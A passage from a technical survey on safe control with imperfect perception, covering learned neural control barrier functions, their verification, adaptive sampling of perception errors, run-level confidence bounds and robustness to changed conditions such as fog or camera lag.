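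Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the worst value of a over the whole set but evaluates b only at the estimate. It had no violations or timeouts in this test and needed 2.3 ms per step. In the lane example with positions from 2.6 to 3.4 m, however, it would allow 0.0115 m/s, which exceeds the safe limit of 0.0101 m/s. The filter therefore needs a further check, which computes how much weaker the chosen command's effect could be at another state in the set. If the inequality holds by at least that margin, the command is safe at every state in the set. Otherwise, the command may still be safe, but the check does not prove it.

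## Training the controller and choosing where to sample next

The filters in the previous section start from a barrier function that an engineer has already found, and they solve an optimisation problem at every control step. Sun and colleagues instead train two neural networks together before the system runs, one as the controller and the other as the barrier function h. Both networks are small, with three layers and 128 neurons in the hidden layer.

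### Two losses

The training data come from the fitted Gaussian process, so this stage needs no further runs of the perception module. Sun and colleagues draw 10,000 readings uniformly from the state space, compute the high-confidence set for each, and draw 32 states uniformly from each set. This gives 320,000 pairs of a reading x̂ and a state x that could have produced it.

For each pair, the first loss measures how far the robust barrier condition fails:

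max(0, −[∇h(x)·f(x, c(x̂)) + α(h(x))]).

The loss is zero where the condition holds. In the lane example, with h = 3.5² − p², suppose the set runs from 2.6 to 3.4 m and the network commands an outward velocity of 0.05 m/s. The condition holds at the centre of the set but fails beyond 3.04 m, and at 3.4 m the loss is 0.27. About 46 percent of the sampled states therefore push the network towards a lower velocity. Training can also reduce the loss by changing h.

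Changing h alone could satisfy the condition trivially, with h = 0 everywhere. The second loss prevents this. It equals −h(x) for a state x inside the safe set S and +h(x) for a state outside, so it falls as h becomes positive inside S and negative outside. Sun and colleagues add the two losses with weights of 0.01 and 1, respectively, and minimise the average over all pairs for 30 epochs (passes through the data).

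This combination has two weaknesses. With α(h) = 0.1h, multiplying h by ten multiplies both losses by ten. Once the total is negative, the network can keep lowering it forever by scaling up h, which doesn't make the controller any safer. With these weights, a barrier violation of 1 also adds no more to the total than an error of 0.01 in h. The total can therefore be low despite violations, so engineers should monitor the first loss separately.

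*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that avoids the scaling problem. Apart from some smoothing, the loss penalises a safe state only while h at that state is below a small margin, so raising h further barely reduces the loss.

The two losses can also conflict. Sun and colleagues want h to be positive on exactly the safe set, but in their cart-pole benchmark that set limits the cart's position and the pole's angle, not their velocities. A cart at the end of its track and moving outward will leave the set whatever force the controller applies. So no h that is positive on the whole set can satisfy the barrier condition everywhere, even with perfect perception. Vertovec and colleagues require only that the region where h is nonnegative lie inside the safe set, so h can be negative at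 such states.

Unlike the two losses above, Rober and colleagues' training method simulates runs of the system. It trains a network to replace the safety margin in their filter. The network first learns to imitate the margin that their worst-case filter computes. They then simulate whole trajectories with a constant estimation error and adjust the network to reduce safety violations, departures from the ordinary controller's commands, and the margin itself. The network receives the size of the possible error as an input, so it can be more cautious when the estimate is poor. Sun and colleagues' controller cannot do this because it receives only the centre of the set. Rober and colleagues' trained filter let a four-legged robot cross an obstacle field where a standard filter had caused a collision, but it has no formal guarantee.

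### Why a low loss is not a proof

The safety theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in every set, but training checks only 32 states per set. Suppose the violations lie at one end of an ellipsoid, in the last fifth of the distance from the centre to the surface. The chance that 32 random states all miss that region is 3 percent with one uncertain component, 18 percent with two, and 61 percent with four. The sets for neighbouring readings overlap, so the real coverage is denser than in this example, but no finite number of samples covers every state.

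Training can be improved with little extra computation by searching for violations instead of waiting for random samples to hit them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program starts from many candidate states, follows the gradient towards lower values of the condition, and moves any state that leaves the allowed region back into it. Any violations it finds can go into the training data, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

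A proof has to cover whole regions at once. For a given box-shaped region, the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier computes a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below the barrier expression. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the barrier condition holds at every state in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and tries again.

Splitting helps because it tightens the bounds on each neuron's output. A common type of neuron takes an input y and outputs max(0, y), which is zero for negative inputs and y for positive ones. For inputs between −1 and 1, the verifier can bound the output between 0 and (y + 1)/2, which leaves a gap of up to 1. If a split confines the input to positive values, the bounds become exact.

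Vertovec and colleagues extended this technique to the gradient of a neural barrier function, which appears in the barrier condition, for many types of neuron. They verified all six of their test cases completely. The fastest took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas. The slowest took 36 minutes and required 3.0 million regions, on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Most of the splitting happened where h or the barrier expression was close to zero. Their largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, so the method should be able to verify networks of the size that Sun and colleagues use.

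These tests assume that the controller knows the state. With a perception module, the verifier has to consider readings and states together and prove, for every pair, that

∇h(x)·f(x, c(x̂)) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, or x lies outside g(x̂).

Li and colleagues show how to handle "either–or" conditions like this one, and they treat a state and a bounded disturbance jointly in the same way. The number of variables grows, but components that the controller knows exactly count only once. Lane keeping would need four variables, the Dubins vehicle five and the cart-pole six. The verifier supports all the operations in the GP formulas, such as exponentials and matrix products, but its bounds on a GP with hundreds of samples would probably be loose. Engineers could avoid most of this work by checking every possible centre against the largest ellipsoid that the GP produces around it.

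The verifier also needs guaranteed bounds on the dynamics f. A formula or a neural-network model provides them. Sun and colleagues assume only the ability to run a simulator at chosen points, which is not enough to guarantee bounds. Vertovec and colleagues note that a limit on how fast f changes can supply the missing information.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use a training loss based on guaranteed bounds over entire regions instead of values at sampled states, so a loss of zero proves safety. On 13 benchmarks with two to nine dimensions, training reached zero loss from all ten random starting points. The networks had at most ten neurons per layer, and the systems had fixed dynamics with no controller to train. A loss above zero is inconclusive because the bounds may be too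 loose or the network too simple. On one benchmark, the simplest network never reached zero loss in 10,000 epochs.

A finished controller can also be verified without a barrier function. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether the worst possible sequence of perception errors could bring a system with a given controller and state estimator to a failure state before a fixed time. The result does not cover failures after that time.

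### The adaptive loop

If the trained controller still violates the robust barrier condition, Sun and colleagues collect more data where it failed. A hard sample is a reading at which the controller violates this condition for some sampled state.

1. Run the perception module at random states and fit the GP to the errors.
2. Compute the high-confidence sets, and train the controller and the barrier function.
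3. Collect the hard samples. If there are none, return the controller and the state estimator.
4. For each hard sample, run the module at the centre of its high-confidence set and record the new reading with that state.
5. Refit the GP with the new pairs and return to step 2, for at most six rounds.

Ideally, step 4 would record the true state behind the failing reading, but that state is unknown because the reading was drawn at random and did not come from the module. The module can instead be run at the centre of the set, which is the GP's best estimate of the state.

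If violations remain after six rounds, the algorithm returns its last batch of samples as a diagnosis. In the printed algorithm, this batch contains the states from step 4 and the module's readings at those states. These readings can differ from the ones that caused the failures, so engineers should save the failing readings too.

Each hard sample requires one run of the module. If 5 percent of the 10,000 readings are hard, a single round adds 500 runs, many of them at nearly identical states. Large data sets also slow down the GP and, according to Sun and colleagues, would require approximate methods. Merging nearby hard samples before running the module would reduce both the number of runs and the size of the data set.

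Sun and colleagues attribute hard samples to sets that are too large. Hard samples may also occur because training stopped too early, or because the safe set contains states from which no controller can recover, as in the cart-pole example. More perception data cannot solve either problem. A simple test is to retrain with the sets shrunk to single points and check whether the violations remain. If they do, perception is not the cause.

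### Where accuracy is needed

The loop saves samples because a controller does not need the same accuracy everywhere. In the lane example, an uncertainty of ±0.4 m around the lane centre still allows the car to move at up to 1.5 m/s in either direction, but the same uncertainty around a position 3.0 m from the centre allows only 0.010 m/s outward. Sun and colleagues therefore expect most new samples to fall near the boundary of the safe set.

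Dean and colleagues derived a rule in 2020 that sets the amount of data before anyone trains a controller. They assume that the error at a state x is at most

Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training states within a distance γ of x. The first term covers differences between x and its neighbours, and the second covers noise, which averages out as n grows. The error must stay below the tolerable error ε̄(x) from the previous section, which gives

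n > σ² / (ε̄(x) − Lγ)².

The rule applies only if ε̄(x) is greater than Lγ. Otherwise no amount of data at that spacing is enough, although the formula still returns a positive number. Engineers then have to choose a smaller γ and sample more densely.

In the lane example, this rule asks for the least data at the lane lines, where Sun and colleagues would expect to need the most, because the tolerable error assumes an unlimited command. With a limit U on the size of the command, the same derivation gives a tolerable error of

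½ (a(x) + U‖b(x)‖) / (L_a + U·L_b)

when the controller uses its full command, or ½ a(x)/L_a when it uses none, whichever is larger. The table compares the two cases for Lγ = 0.1 m and σ = 1 m.

| Distance from lane centre | Tolerable error, no limit on command | Samples needed nearby | Tolerable error, at most 0.05 m/s | Samples needed nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.88 m | 2 | 0.88 m | 2 |
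| 1.45 m | 0.72 m | 3 | 0.72 m | 3 |
| 3.5 m | 1.75 m | 1 | 0.22 m | 71 |

With a realistic limit, the rule is consistent with Sun and colleagues' intuition. It lets engineers plan the whole data set in advance, but it requires the constants L and σ, which are hard to obtain for a neural network. The adaptive loop needs neither constant, and it responds to the failures of the controller that will be deployed. Dean and colleagues used a regular grid in their Segway experiment, so they did not test their rule against other sampling plans.

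Unlike this rule, the adaptive loop accepts readings that several states could produce, but it can go wrong at them.

### When new samples do not help

The lane detector described earlier reports 1.5 m for every position between 1.5 and 2.5 m. With evenly spread samples, the 95 percent interval for the position at that reading is 2.0 ± 0.57 m, and adding more of them does not change it.

The loop, however, adds samples only from the centre of the set. It runs the module at 2.0 m, where the reading is again 1.5 m and the error is exactly the 0.5 m that the GP predicted. Over a hundred of the 10,000 training readings can lie within 5 cm of 1.5 m, so one round can add many such samples. If the GP starts with ten evenly spread samples, adding 30 at the centre halves the standard deviation to 0.14 m. The interval shrinks to 0.28 m either side and misses 43 percent of the positions that produce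 this reading. The hard sample may then disappear and the loop may report success, although the controller is no longer safe for all the positions the car could be in.

Choosing the new state at random from the high-confidence set, instead of always taking its centre, would reduce this effect. The final set still needs a fresh batch of states, as explained earlier for adaptively chosen samples.

A query at the centre can also return a different reading from the one that failed. The same detector never reports a position strictly between 1.5 and 2.5 m, but the training procedure draws readings from the whole state space and may draw 2.0 m. If the set there is too wide, the loop runs the module at a state near 2.0 m and gets a reading of 1.5 m. If the GP's length scale is short, this new sample provides little information about a reading of 2.0 m, so the set stays wide and the next round repeats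 the query. The loop can then fail because of a reading that never occurs. Drawing the training readings from actual runs of the module would avoid this but would require more runs.

For a reading that comes equally often from +1 m and −1 m, the centre is 0 m. If the module works properly at 0 m, it reports 0 m, which adds no data for the ambiguous reading. The set rightly stays wide, and the loop correctly returns a failure if no command suits both positions.

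### Three benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two systems with artificial perception errors and on lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. In CARLA, the car drives at constant speed and has a front-facing camera. YOLOP, a neural network for driving scenes, detects the lane boundaries, and geometric formulas from Hsieh and colleagues convert them into a lateral position and heading.

The researchers measured safety by simulating 10-second runs and calculating the share that left the safe set. They started each run from a state from which the system would leave the set within one second under zero control input. Starting far from the boundary would have made every controller look safer. In the baseline, they switched off the GP and treated each reading as the true state.

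| Benchmark | Error in the readings | Safe set | Share of unsafe runs without the GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins vehicle | heading too high by sin(p_x + p_y) | a marked area of the plane | 0.58 |
| Cart-pole | velocity too high by sin(2p + 4θ), angular velocity by cos(2p + 4θ) | \|p\| < 3 and \|θ\| < π/6 | 0.85 |
| Lane keeping in CARLA | errors of the lane detection | \|p\| < 3.5 | 0.61 |

With the GP and 95 percent sets, the method found controllers that handled the perception errors in all three benchmarks. The researchers also compared the adaptive loop with a version that replaced the hard samples with states drawn uniformly from the state space. Both versions produced safe controllers, but adaptive sampling led to fewer unsafe runs for the same number of samples. On the Dubins vehicle, the adaptive samples clustered in the parts of the state space that mattered for safety.

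Comparison with the baseline does not show which part of the method produced the improvement, because switching off the GP removes both the correction of the reading and the high-confidence set around it. A third controller, trained on the corrected reading alone, would have separated the two effects. For the Dubins vehicle and the cart-pole, the correction may account for most of the gain, because the error is an exact function of quantities the controller observes, and little uncertainty remains once the GP has learned it.

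These two benchmarks are also ideal for the adaptive loop. When the loop runs the module at the centre of a set, the observed quantities are the same as in the failing reading, so the module makes the error that the GP needs to learn. The other reported values may differ, but they do not affect the error.

Neither system has ambiguous readings, so only lane keeping could show whether such readings keep the sets wide or make them shrink wrongly. For lane keeping, Sun and colleagues report the share of unsafe runs, but not how often the network confused different positions or how often the 95 percent sets contained the true state.

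## From a single reading to a whole run

The 95 percent confidence level applies to a single reading, but each of Sun and colleagues' 10-second runs contains 100 readings if the car takes ten per second. If misses were independent, only about 0.6 percent of such runs would have no misses.

### Dividing the failure probability among the readings

The simplest remedy is to require higher confidence at each reading. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities, by the same union bound used for the sides of a box. For 95 percent confidence over 100 readings, each reading may miss with probability 0.05/100 = 0.0005, so each set needs 99.95 percent confidence.

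With two uncertain components, the ellipse multiplier is √(−2 ln m), where m is the allowed miss probability. The multiplier rises from 2.45 to 3.90, so the ellipse in the earlier car example extends 0.78 metres from its centre instead of 0.49 metres, and its area grows by a factor of 2.5.

| Length of run, at ten readings per second | Allowed miss probability per reading | Ellipse multiplier | Fresh states needed to confirm it, if none is a miss |
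|---|---|---|---|
| A single reading | 5% | 2.45 | 59 |
| 10 seconds | 0.05% | 3.90 | 6,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.0083% | 4.33 | 36,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.00014% | 5.19 | 2.2 million |

The multiplier grows slowly only because the Gaussian distribution has very thin tails. Suppose the GP has learned the right standard deviation, but the errors in one component follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. An interval of ±1.96σ misses 5.3 percent of the errors, so a test at the 95 percent level would hardly reveal a problem. The 99.95 percent interval, ±3.48σ, misses 0.64 percent of them, which is 13 times the stated rate. Over 100 readings, the union bound then allows a miss in up to 64 percent of runs.

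Real misses also come in clusters, because neighbouring states tend to have similar errors. The randomness comes from differences between runs, such as the starting position. If 5 percent of readings miss, a run of 100 readings contains five misses on average. If misses always come in blocks of 25, five runs contain one block on average, so at least 80 percent of runs contain no misses.

The union bound remains valid because it counts a run with 25 misses 25 times, which can only make the sum too large. But a cluster of misses is more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones, because one bad command lasting a tenth of a second moves the car very little, while 25 in a row can push it over the line.

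A uniform error bound makes this division unnecessary. Combined with a valid limit on the scatter, it holds for every state at once with probability 1 − δ, however long the run lasts and whatever the controller does, but the norm limit B is still the difficulty.

### Holding the command between readings

A union bound requires a finite number of readings. In Sun and colleagues' theory, the command changes continuously with the reading, so even a short run contains infinitely many readings. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by holding each command constant until the next reading.

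1. When a reading arrives, the true state is within a distance ε of the perceived state with probability 1 − α. (Here α is a miss probability, not the function in the barrier condition.)
2. The system never moves faster than some speed F, so after a time t the true state is within ε + F·t of that reading.
3. The controller chooses a command that satisfies the measurement-robust barrier condition for a larger radius Δ.
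4. It holds this command for a time (Δ − ε)/F and then takes a new reading. Until then the true state stays within Δ, so the command remains safe.

If the car's lateral speed is at most 0.5 m/s and readings arrive ten times per second, Δ has to exceed ε by only 5 cm.

In this setting the sensor noise is random, so repeated readings at one state differ. The researchers record many readings at each point of a grid of states and take a high quantile of the errors at each point. They set ε to the largest of these quantiles plus an allowance for states between grid points.

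For a run with m readings, their theorem gives a safety probability of at least (1 − α)^m. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that earlier readings don't make a new one more likely to miss. This is reasonable for sensor noise that is independent from one reading to the next, but not for a neural network that repeats its mistakes. The union bound doesn't need this assumption and gives 1 − mα, which is only slightly lower when α is small. For 100 readings with α = 0.0005, the two results are 95.1 and 95.0 percent.

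Yang and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated one-tenth-scale race car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A neural network estimated the car's state from 64 noisy laser distance measurements. With the robust condition, 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 percent of runs with the standard barrier condition.

The theorem does not explain this result. The researchers set α to 0.25, which gave ε = 0.34 m, and chose Δ = 0.35 m. The car could move at up to 1 m/s in each of two directions, or 1.41 m/s diagonally, so it needed a new reading every 7 ms. A 30-second run then has more than 4,000 readings, and 0.75 to that power is practically zero.

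A 95 percent guarantee at the same rate of readings would require an α of about 0.000012. Estimating such an extreme quantile takes at least 83,000 readings at every grid point, but the researchers had only 12,500 calibration readings in total. With the same ε, raising Δ to 0.5 m would cut the readings per run to about 265, but each command would have to be safe for every position within half a metre of the estimate, in a corridor only three times as wide.

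### Calibrating on whole runs

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat a whole run as one data point. They record many runs of the same controller from independently drawn starting states and divide the state space into regions. For each region, they note the largest perception error in each run that passes through it. The region's error margin is a high quantile of these maxima.

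A single margin therefore covers every visit to a region during a run, and the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. The method still needs a union bound, but over regions instead of time steps. If the failure probabilities assigned to the regions add up to 5 percent, all errors in a new run stay within their margins with probability at least 95 percent. The new run must have the same length, the same controller and a starting state from the same distribution.

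Dividing the 5 percent failure probability among regions instead of steps makes better use of the data. One of the paper's experiments had 1,500 calibration runs of 90 steps each. Dividing the 5 percent among 90 steps would need at least 1,799 runs for any finite margin. With an equal split among three regions, each region's margin is the 25th largest of its 1,500 per-run maxima, if every run visits every region.

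Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a search algorithm that prioritises small margins in places the system visits often, especially early in a run, since early uncertainty has more time to grow. The search can also give regions different confidence levels. It uses separate runs from the ones that set the final margins, because reusing the same runs would invalidate the guarantee.

They then compute a reachable set for each step, which contains every state the system could be in if all errors stay within their margins. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least the stated confidence. The table compares their best results with those of an earlier conformal method whose margins vary with time instead of state.

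| Test | Measure | State-dependent margins | Time-dependent margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | Total width of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| | Test runs with all errors within the margins | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| | Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Race car, 9 regions | Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| | Proven distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
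| | Test runs with all errors within the margins | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| | Verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

In Mountain Car, a standard benchmark, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and the errors depended strongly on the position. State-dependent margins helped considerably, but with only two regions the total width was 9.5 or more, worse than any of the time-dependent results. The race car used laser distances to drive around a corner, where most of the large errors occurred, and its improvement was small.

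Verification is slow because a reachable set that crosses a region boundary splits into branches, and the software has to follow each one. The race car's controller adds more branches because it always steers fully left or fully right. Merging similar branches saves time but enlarges the sets. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. With up to 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 21 cm. Allowing more branches did not increase that distance.

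The same calibration would work for the GP's ellipsoids. For each recorded run, engineers would compute the largest value of D, the distance in standard deviations from the ellipsoid's centre to the true state. The 95 percent quantile of these values would replace the multiplier 3.90. This calibration would account for clustering and heavy tails, and would require at least 19 runs.

### Reachability under the worst errors

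*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from the failure states. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, by Lin, Pinto and Bansal, applies it to a controller that receives imperfect state estimates. The method uses a function l(x) that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative at failure states. It computes V(x, t), the lowest value that l can reach between time t and the end of the run when the estimation errors are as harmful as possible.

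The computation starts at the end of the run, where V equals l, and steps backwards. At each state, it selects the error within a given bound that leads the controller to the most harmful command. If V is positive at the starting state, no sequence of errors within the bound can cause a failure during the run. For a neural-network controller, finding the worst error exactly can be too hard. In that case, the computation finds a range containing every command the network could give and assumes the worst command in that range. This never accepts an unsafe controller, although it can reject a safe one.

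For example, suppose a car moves towards the lane centre at a velocity proportional to its perceived distance from the centre. If the reading can be off by up to 2 m, the worst errors hold the car 2 m off centre, still 1.5 m from the line. Reachability analysis can therefore prove this controller safe, whereas the measurement-robust barrier condition had no solution for an error of 2 m around the lane centre.

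The analysis contains no probabilities, but if all errors in a run stay within the bound with 95 percent probability, the run is safe with at least that probability. Any of the run-level error bounds above can therefore supply the input. The worst case allows the error to change arbitrarily from moment to moment, which a real module may never do. The method can compare controller settings, but it does not design the best controller for uncertain estimates, because standard Hamilton–Jacobi control assumes that the controller knows the state.

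### Planning around poor perception

VISION-SLS, the method of Leeman and colleagues, plans a path and a feedback controller together for a fixed number of steps. The controller corrects the planned commands according to the differences between actual and expected measurements. In a linear approximation, the perception errors eⱼ at earlier steps contribute

Σⱼ Φₖⱼ eⱼ

to the deviation from the plan at step k, where the numbers Φₖⱼ depend on the feedback. If each error is at most bⱼ in size, this contribution is at most Σⱼ |Φₖⱼ| bⱼ. The planner adds similar terms for disturbances and for the error of the linear approximation, and keeps the path at least that far from every constraint.

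The bounds bⱼ depend on where the path goes, so the planner can avoid places where perception is poor. In a simulated car park, an obstruction hid the middle from an overhead camera. VISION-SLS drove around the hidden area, while a planner that assumed perfect readings drove through it and ended up with much greater uncertainty.

The safety guarantee requires the error bounds to hold throughout the run. Leeman and colleagues fit a polynomial bound to recorded errors with a procedure that allows some errors to exceed it. The bound held at 91.4 percent of 500 random test states when fitted to 50 samples, and at 99 percent when fitted to 500 or more. A plan for the car has 30 steps, so if the bound holds with 99 percent probability at each reading, the union bound guarantees only that it holds for the whole run with at least 70 percent probability.

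The observed results were much better. The car violated a constraint in 1.6 percent of 750 simulated runs, compared with 6.5 percent for the planner that assumed perfect readings. In Yang and colleagues' race-car setting, VISION-SLS was safe in all runs. An error outside its bound often does no harm, because the margins allow for the worst errors at every step, and these rarely occur together.

### When the controller changes the coverage

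Average coverage depends on which states the system visits, and the controller determines those states. Suppose the sets contain the true position 99 percent of the time in the middle of the lane but only 50 percent of the time near the lines. If a cautious controller keeps the vehicle near the lines only 1 percent of the time, overall coverage is 98.5 percent. If a new controller uses these sets to drive closer to the lines, and the vehicle is there 20 percent of the time, coverage falls to 89 percent, although neither the perception module nor the sets have changed.

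*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this effect *closed-loop distribution shift* and credits the concept to Mei and co-workers. Geng and colleagues avoid the shift because their controller is fixed and does not use the error margins. Sun and colleagues' controller depends on the size of the sets through its training. If engineers enlarge the sets after recording runs and then retrain the controller, the old runs no longer represent its behaviour.

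One response is to recalibrate repeatedly. *Who Moved My Distribution?* deals with vehicles that react to each other, and alternates between collecting runs with the current controller and updating the margins until they settle. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead bounds how much the error can grow when the controller changes. It analyses how sensitive the trajectories are to the change and enlarges the margin accordingly, which preserves the guarantee across updates. Its errors come from a learned dynamics model, so using the method for perception would require a similar sensitivity analysis that includes the perception module.

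Engineers can also freeze the controller and the sets and test complete runs. If k of N independent runs fail, the probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution (*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, 2025). Yang and colleagues had 93 safe runs out of 100, which puts the 5th percentile of this distribution at 87 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, at least 87 percent of such runs are safe, which is far more informative than a theoretical bound near zero.

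This test needs no barrier function or error model, and it works however the misses cluster. Fifty-nine runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent. The result applies only to runs of the same length from the same distribution of starting states, and any later change to the controller requires a new test.

### Intersecting each set with a prediction

Each set so far comes from a single reading, but the previous set also limits where the car can be now. If the car was between 2.5 and 2.9 m from the lane centre a tenth of a second ago and moves sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s, it is now between 2.45 and 2.95 m. Suppose the new reading gives a set from 2.6 to 3.4 m. The car must be in both intervals, so it is between 2.6 and 2.95 m. The barrier condition then allows an outward velocity of 0.060 m/s instead of 0.010 m/s.

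The dynamics and the last command usually give a tighter prediction than a speed limit does. A controller can use this prediction only if it accepts a set that depends on the run's history. Tan and colleagues' filter can work with any suitable uncertainty set, but Sun and colleagues' network uses only the current reading.

Intersecting the sets does not reduce confidence if the guarantee already covers the whole run, because if the initial set and every later set contain the true state, so does every intersection. If the guarantee is only 95 percent per reading, intersection can make errors last longer. A memoryless controller discards a bad set at the next reading, but with intersection, a set that wrongly excludes the true state carries that error into later predictions.

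Intersecting the sets helps most when a reading is ambiguous. If a reading fits positions near both +1 m and −1 m, its set covers both, and a prediction of 0.75 to 1.25 m rules out those near −1 m. But if the car is parked, each new reading gives practically the same set, so intersection adds almost nothing.

Sometimes the two sets do not overlap. The GP in the earlier 99:1 example returns 0.59 to 1.37 m at this reading even when the car is at −1 m. If the prediction is −1.25 to −0.75 m, the intersection is empty. If the motion model is correct, an empty intersection means that the new set or an earlier one missed the true state, and the controller can switch to a fallback such as slowing down.

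## When operating conditions differ from the training data

Every guarantee so far assumes that the perception module makes the same kinds of errors in operation as it did when engineers sampled it. The perception function s of Sun and colleagues includes the environment, so a change in the weather changes s, but the Gaussian process has learned the errors of the old function.

### A familiar reading with an unfamiliar error

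The GP receives the reading and not the image, so its variance grows only when a reading is far from the recorded ones. If fog or glare produces a reading that is close to the recorded ones but has a different error, the high-confidence set stays as small as before.

Suppose engineers have sampled a lane detector densely in clear daylight and found no bias and a scatter of 0.1 m. The 95 percent confidence set then extends about 0.20 m either side of every reading. In fog, the detector reads 0.6 m too low. When the car is 3.2 m from the lane centre, the reading is 2.6 m and the set runs from 2.4 to 2.8 m. The barrier condition from the lane example then allows an outward velocity of 0.079 m/s, although the limit at the true position is 0.031 m/s. When the car is on the line at 3.5 m, the set ends at 3.1 m, so the condition still allows outward motion and continues to do so until the car reaches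 3.9 m.

If σ_f is 0.2 m, the interval would widen to ±0.44 m for a reading far from all the data. Even that interval would not cover this error, because engineers chose σ_f from data that contained no errors this large.

A test on new daylight states would still confirm the stated coverage, and a uniform error bound would still hold for daylight errors, but neither would apply to errors in fog.

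### A quadcopter with a delayed camera

In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured how a set estimator performs when a condition that is not among its inputs changes. Their quadcopter located a landing pad with its camera, and a neural network turned each estimate into an ellipsoid meant to contain the pad. Most of the perception error arose because the camera was not synchronised with the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. The researchers increased the image lag by enlarging the camera's buffer.

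| Camera buffer size | 1 (training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements with the pad outside the ellipsoid | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

The network's inputs include the quadcopter's velocity but not the lag, so it can learn how large the error is at each velocity only for one particular lag. The camera takes 60 images per second. If each extra buffered image adds one frame of delay, increasing the buffer size from 1 to 5 adds 67 ms, during which a quadcopter flying at 1 m/s moves 6.7 cm. A GP with the same inputs could not account for the change in lag either.

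Each test had about 300 measurements, so the lowest rates correspond to a handful of misses at most, while 11.05 percent corresponds to more than 30. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight. It also means that the ellipsoids leave little safety margin for an unexpected change.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues trained their set estimator on data from 20 weather settings and used it to correct the readings of a simulated car. The car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The correction works as follows:

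1. The perception module reports the car's heading, its distance from the lane centre and its distance to the vehicle ahead.
2. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, computes a possible state from this reading. Repeating the computation with newly drawn weights produces a set of states.
3. The program discards states outside a precomputed invariant set and picks the riskiest of the rest. Risk increases as the car gets closer to a collision, to the lane line or to being at right angles to the lane.
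4. The original controller receives the values that a perfect sensor would report in that state.

The safety theorem assumes that the high-confidence set always contains the true state, and that any command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. The second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking that is hard enough for a 10 m gap is also hard enough for a 15 m gap. It fails for the lateral position if the set reaches both sides of the lane, since the two sides need opposite commands.

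The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six weather settings and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect readings, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the perception module. The correction kept those nine safe, along with 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the high-confidence set. On held-out data, the sets contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

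Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and three with another. The third controller was safe on every track in every weather setting. Safety therefore also depends on the controller, which affects both the states the car visits and the consequences of a miss.

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect readings. The correction also added 1.0 to 4.6 percent to the car's time in clear weather, about as much as in fog and rain. The network receives only the reading, so it cannot produce smaller sets in clear weather.

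### Sampling more conditions

In the lane example, pooling data from different conditions can make the interval too wide or too narrow. If half of the samples came from fog, the GP would fit a mean error of 0.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.32 m. The interval would cover the errors in both conditions, but at a reading of 2.6 m it would run from 2.3 to 3.5 m, and the car could not move outward, even in sunshine. If only 5 percent of the samples came from fog, the interval would include errors only up to 0.35 m and miss more than 99 percent of the errors in fog.

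Engineers can avoid this compromise by making fog density an additional input to the GP. Daylight and fog then get separate corrections and separate widths, and the variance grows at fog densities unlike any in the data. But the car then needs an instrument that measures fog density on the road, and each new input requires many more samples. Engineers also have to think of each condition in advance and sample combinations of conditions. In the experiments of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an ensemble of perception models disagreed most when dense fog coincided with a low sun.

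Another option is to certify the system only for some conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, where the conditions are ambient light and the sun's angle. The algorithm samples about 40,000 pairs of states and conditions and fits a bound meant to contain at least 90 percent of the readings. It then computes all the paths the aircraft could take if the readings stay within the bound. If some paths leave the approach corridor, the algorithm removes conditions with large perception errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again.

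After 12 rounds, the remaining conditions formed an irregular region. With normal ambient light and the sun at certain angles, glare made the runway too bright for the software to find its key points. At the same sun angles, landings in much dimmer ambient light were safe because the sun made up for the dimness. A simple minimum for ambient light would have allowed the landings with glare and excluded the safe ones in dim light.

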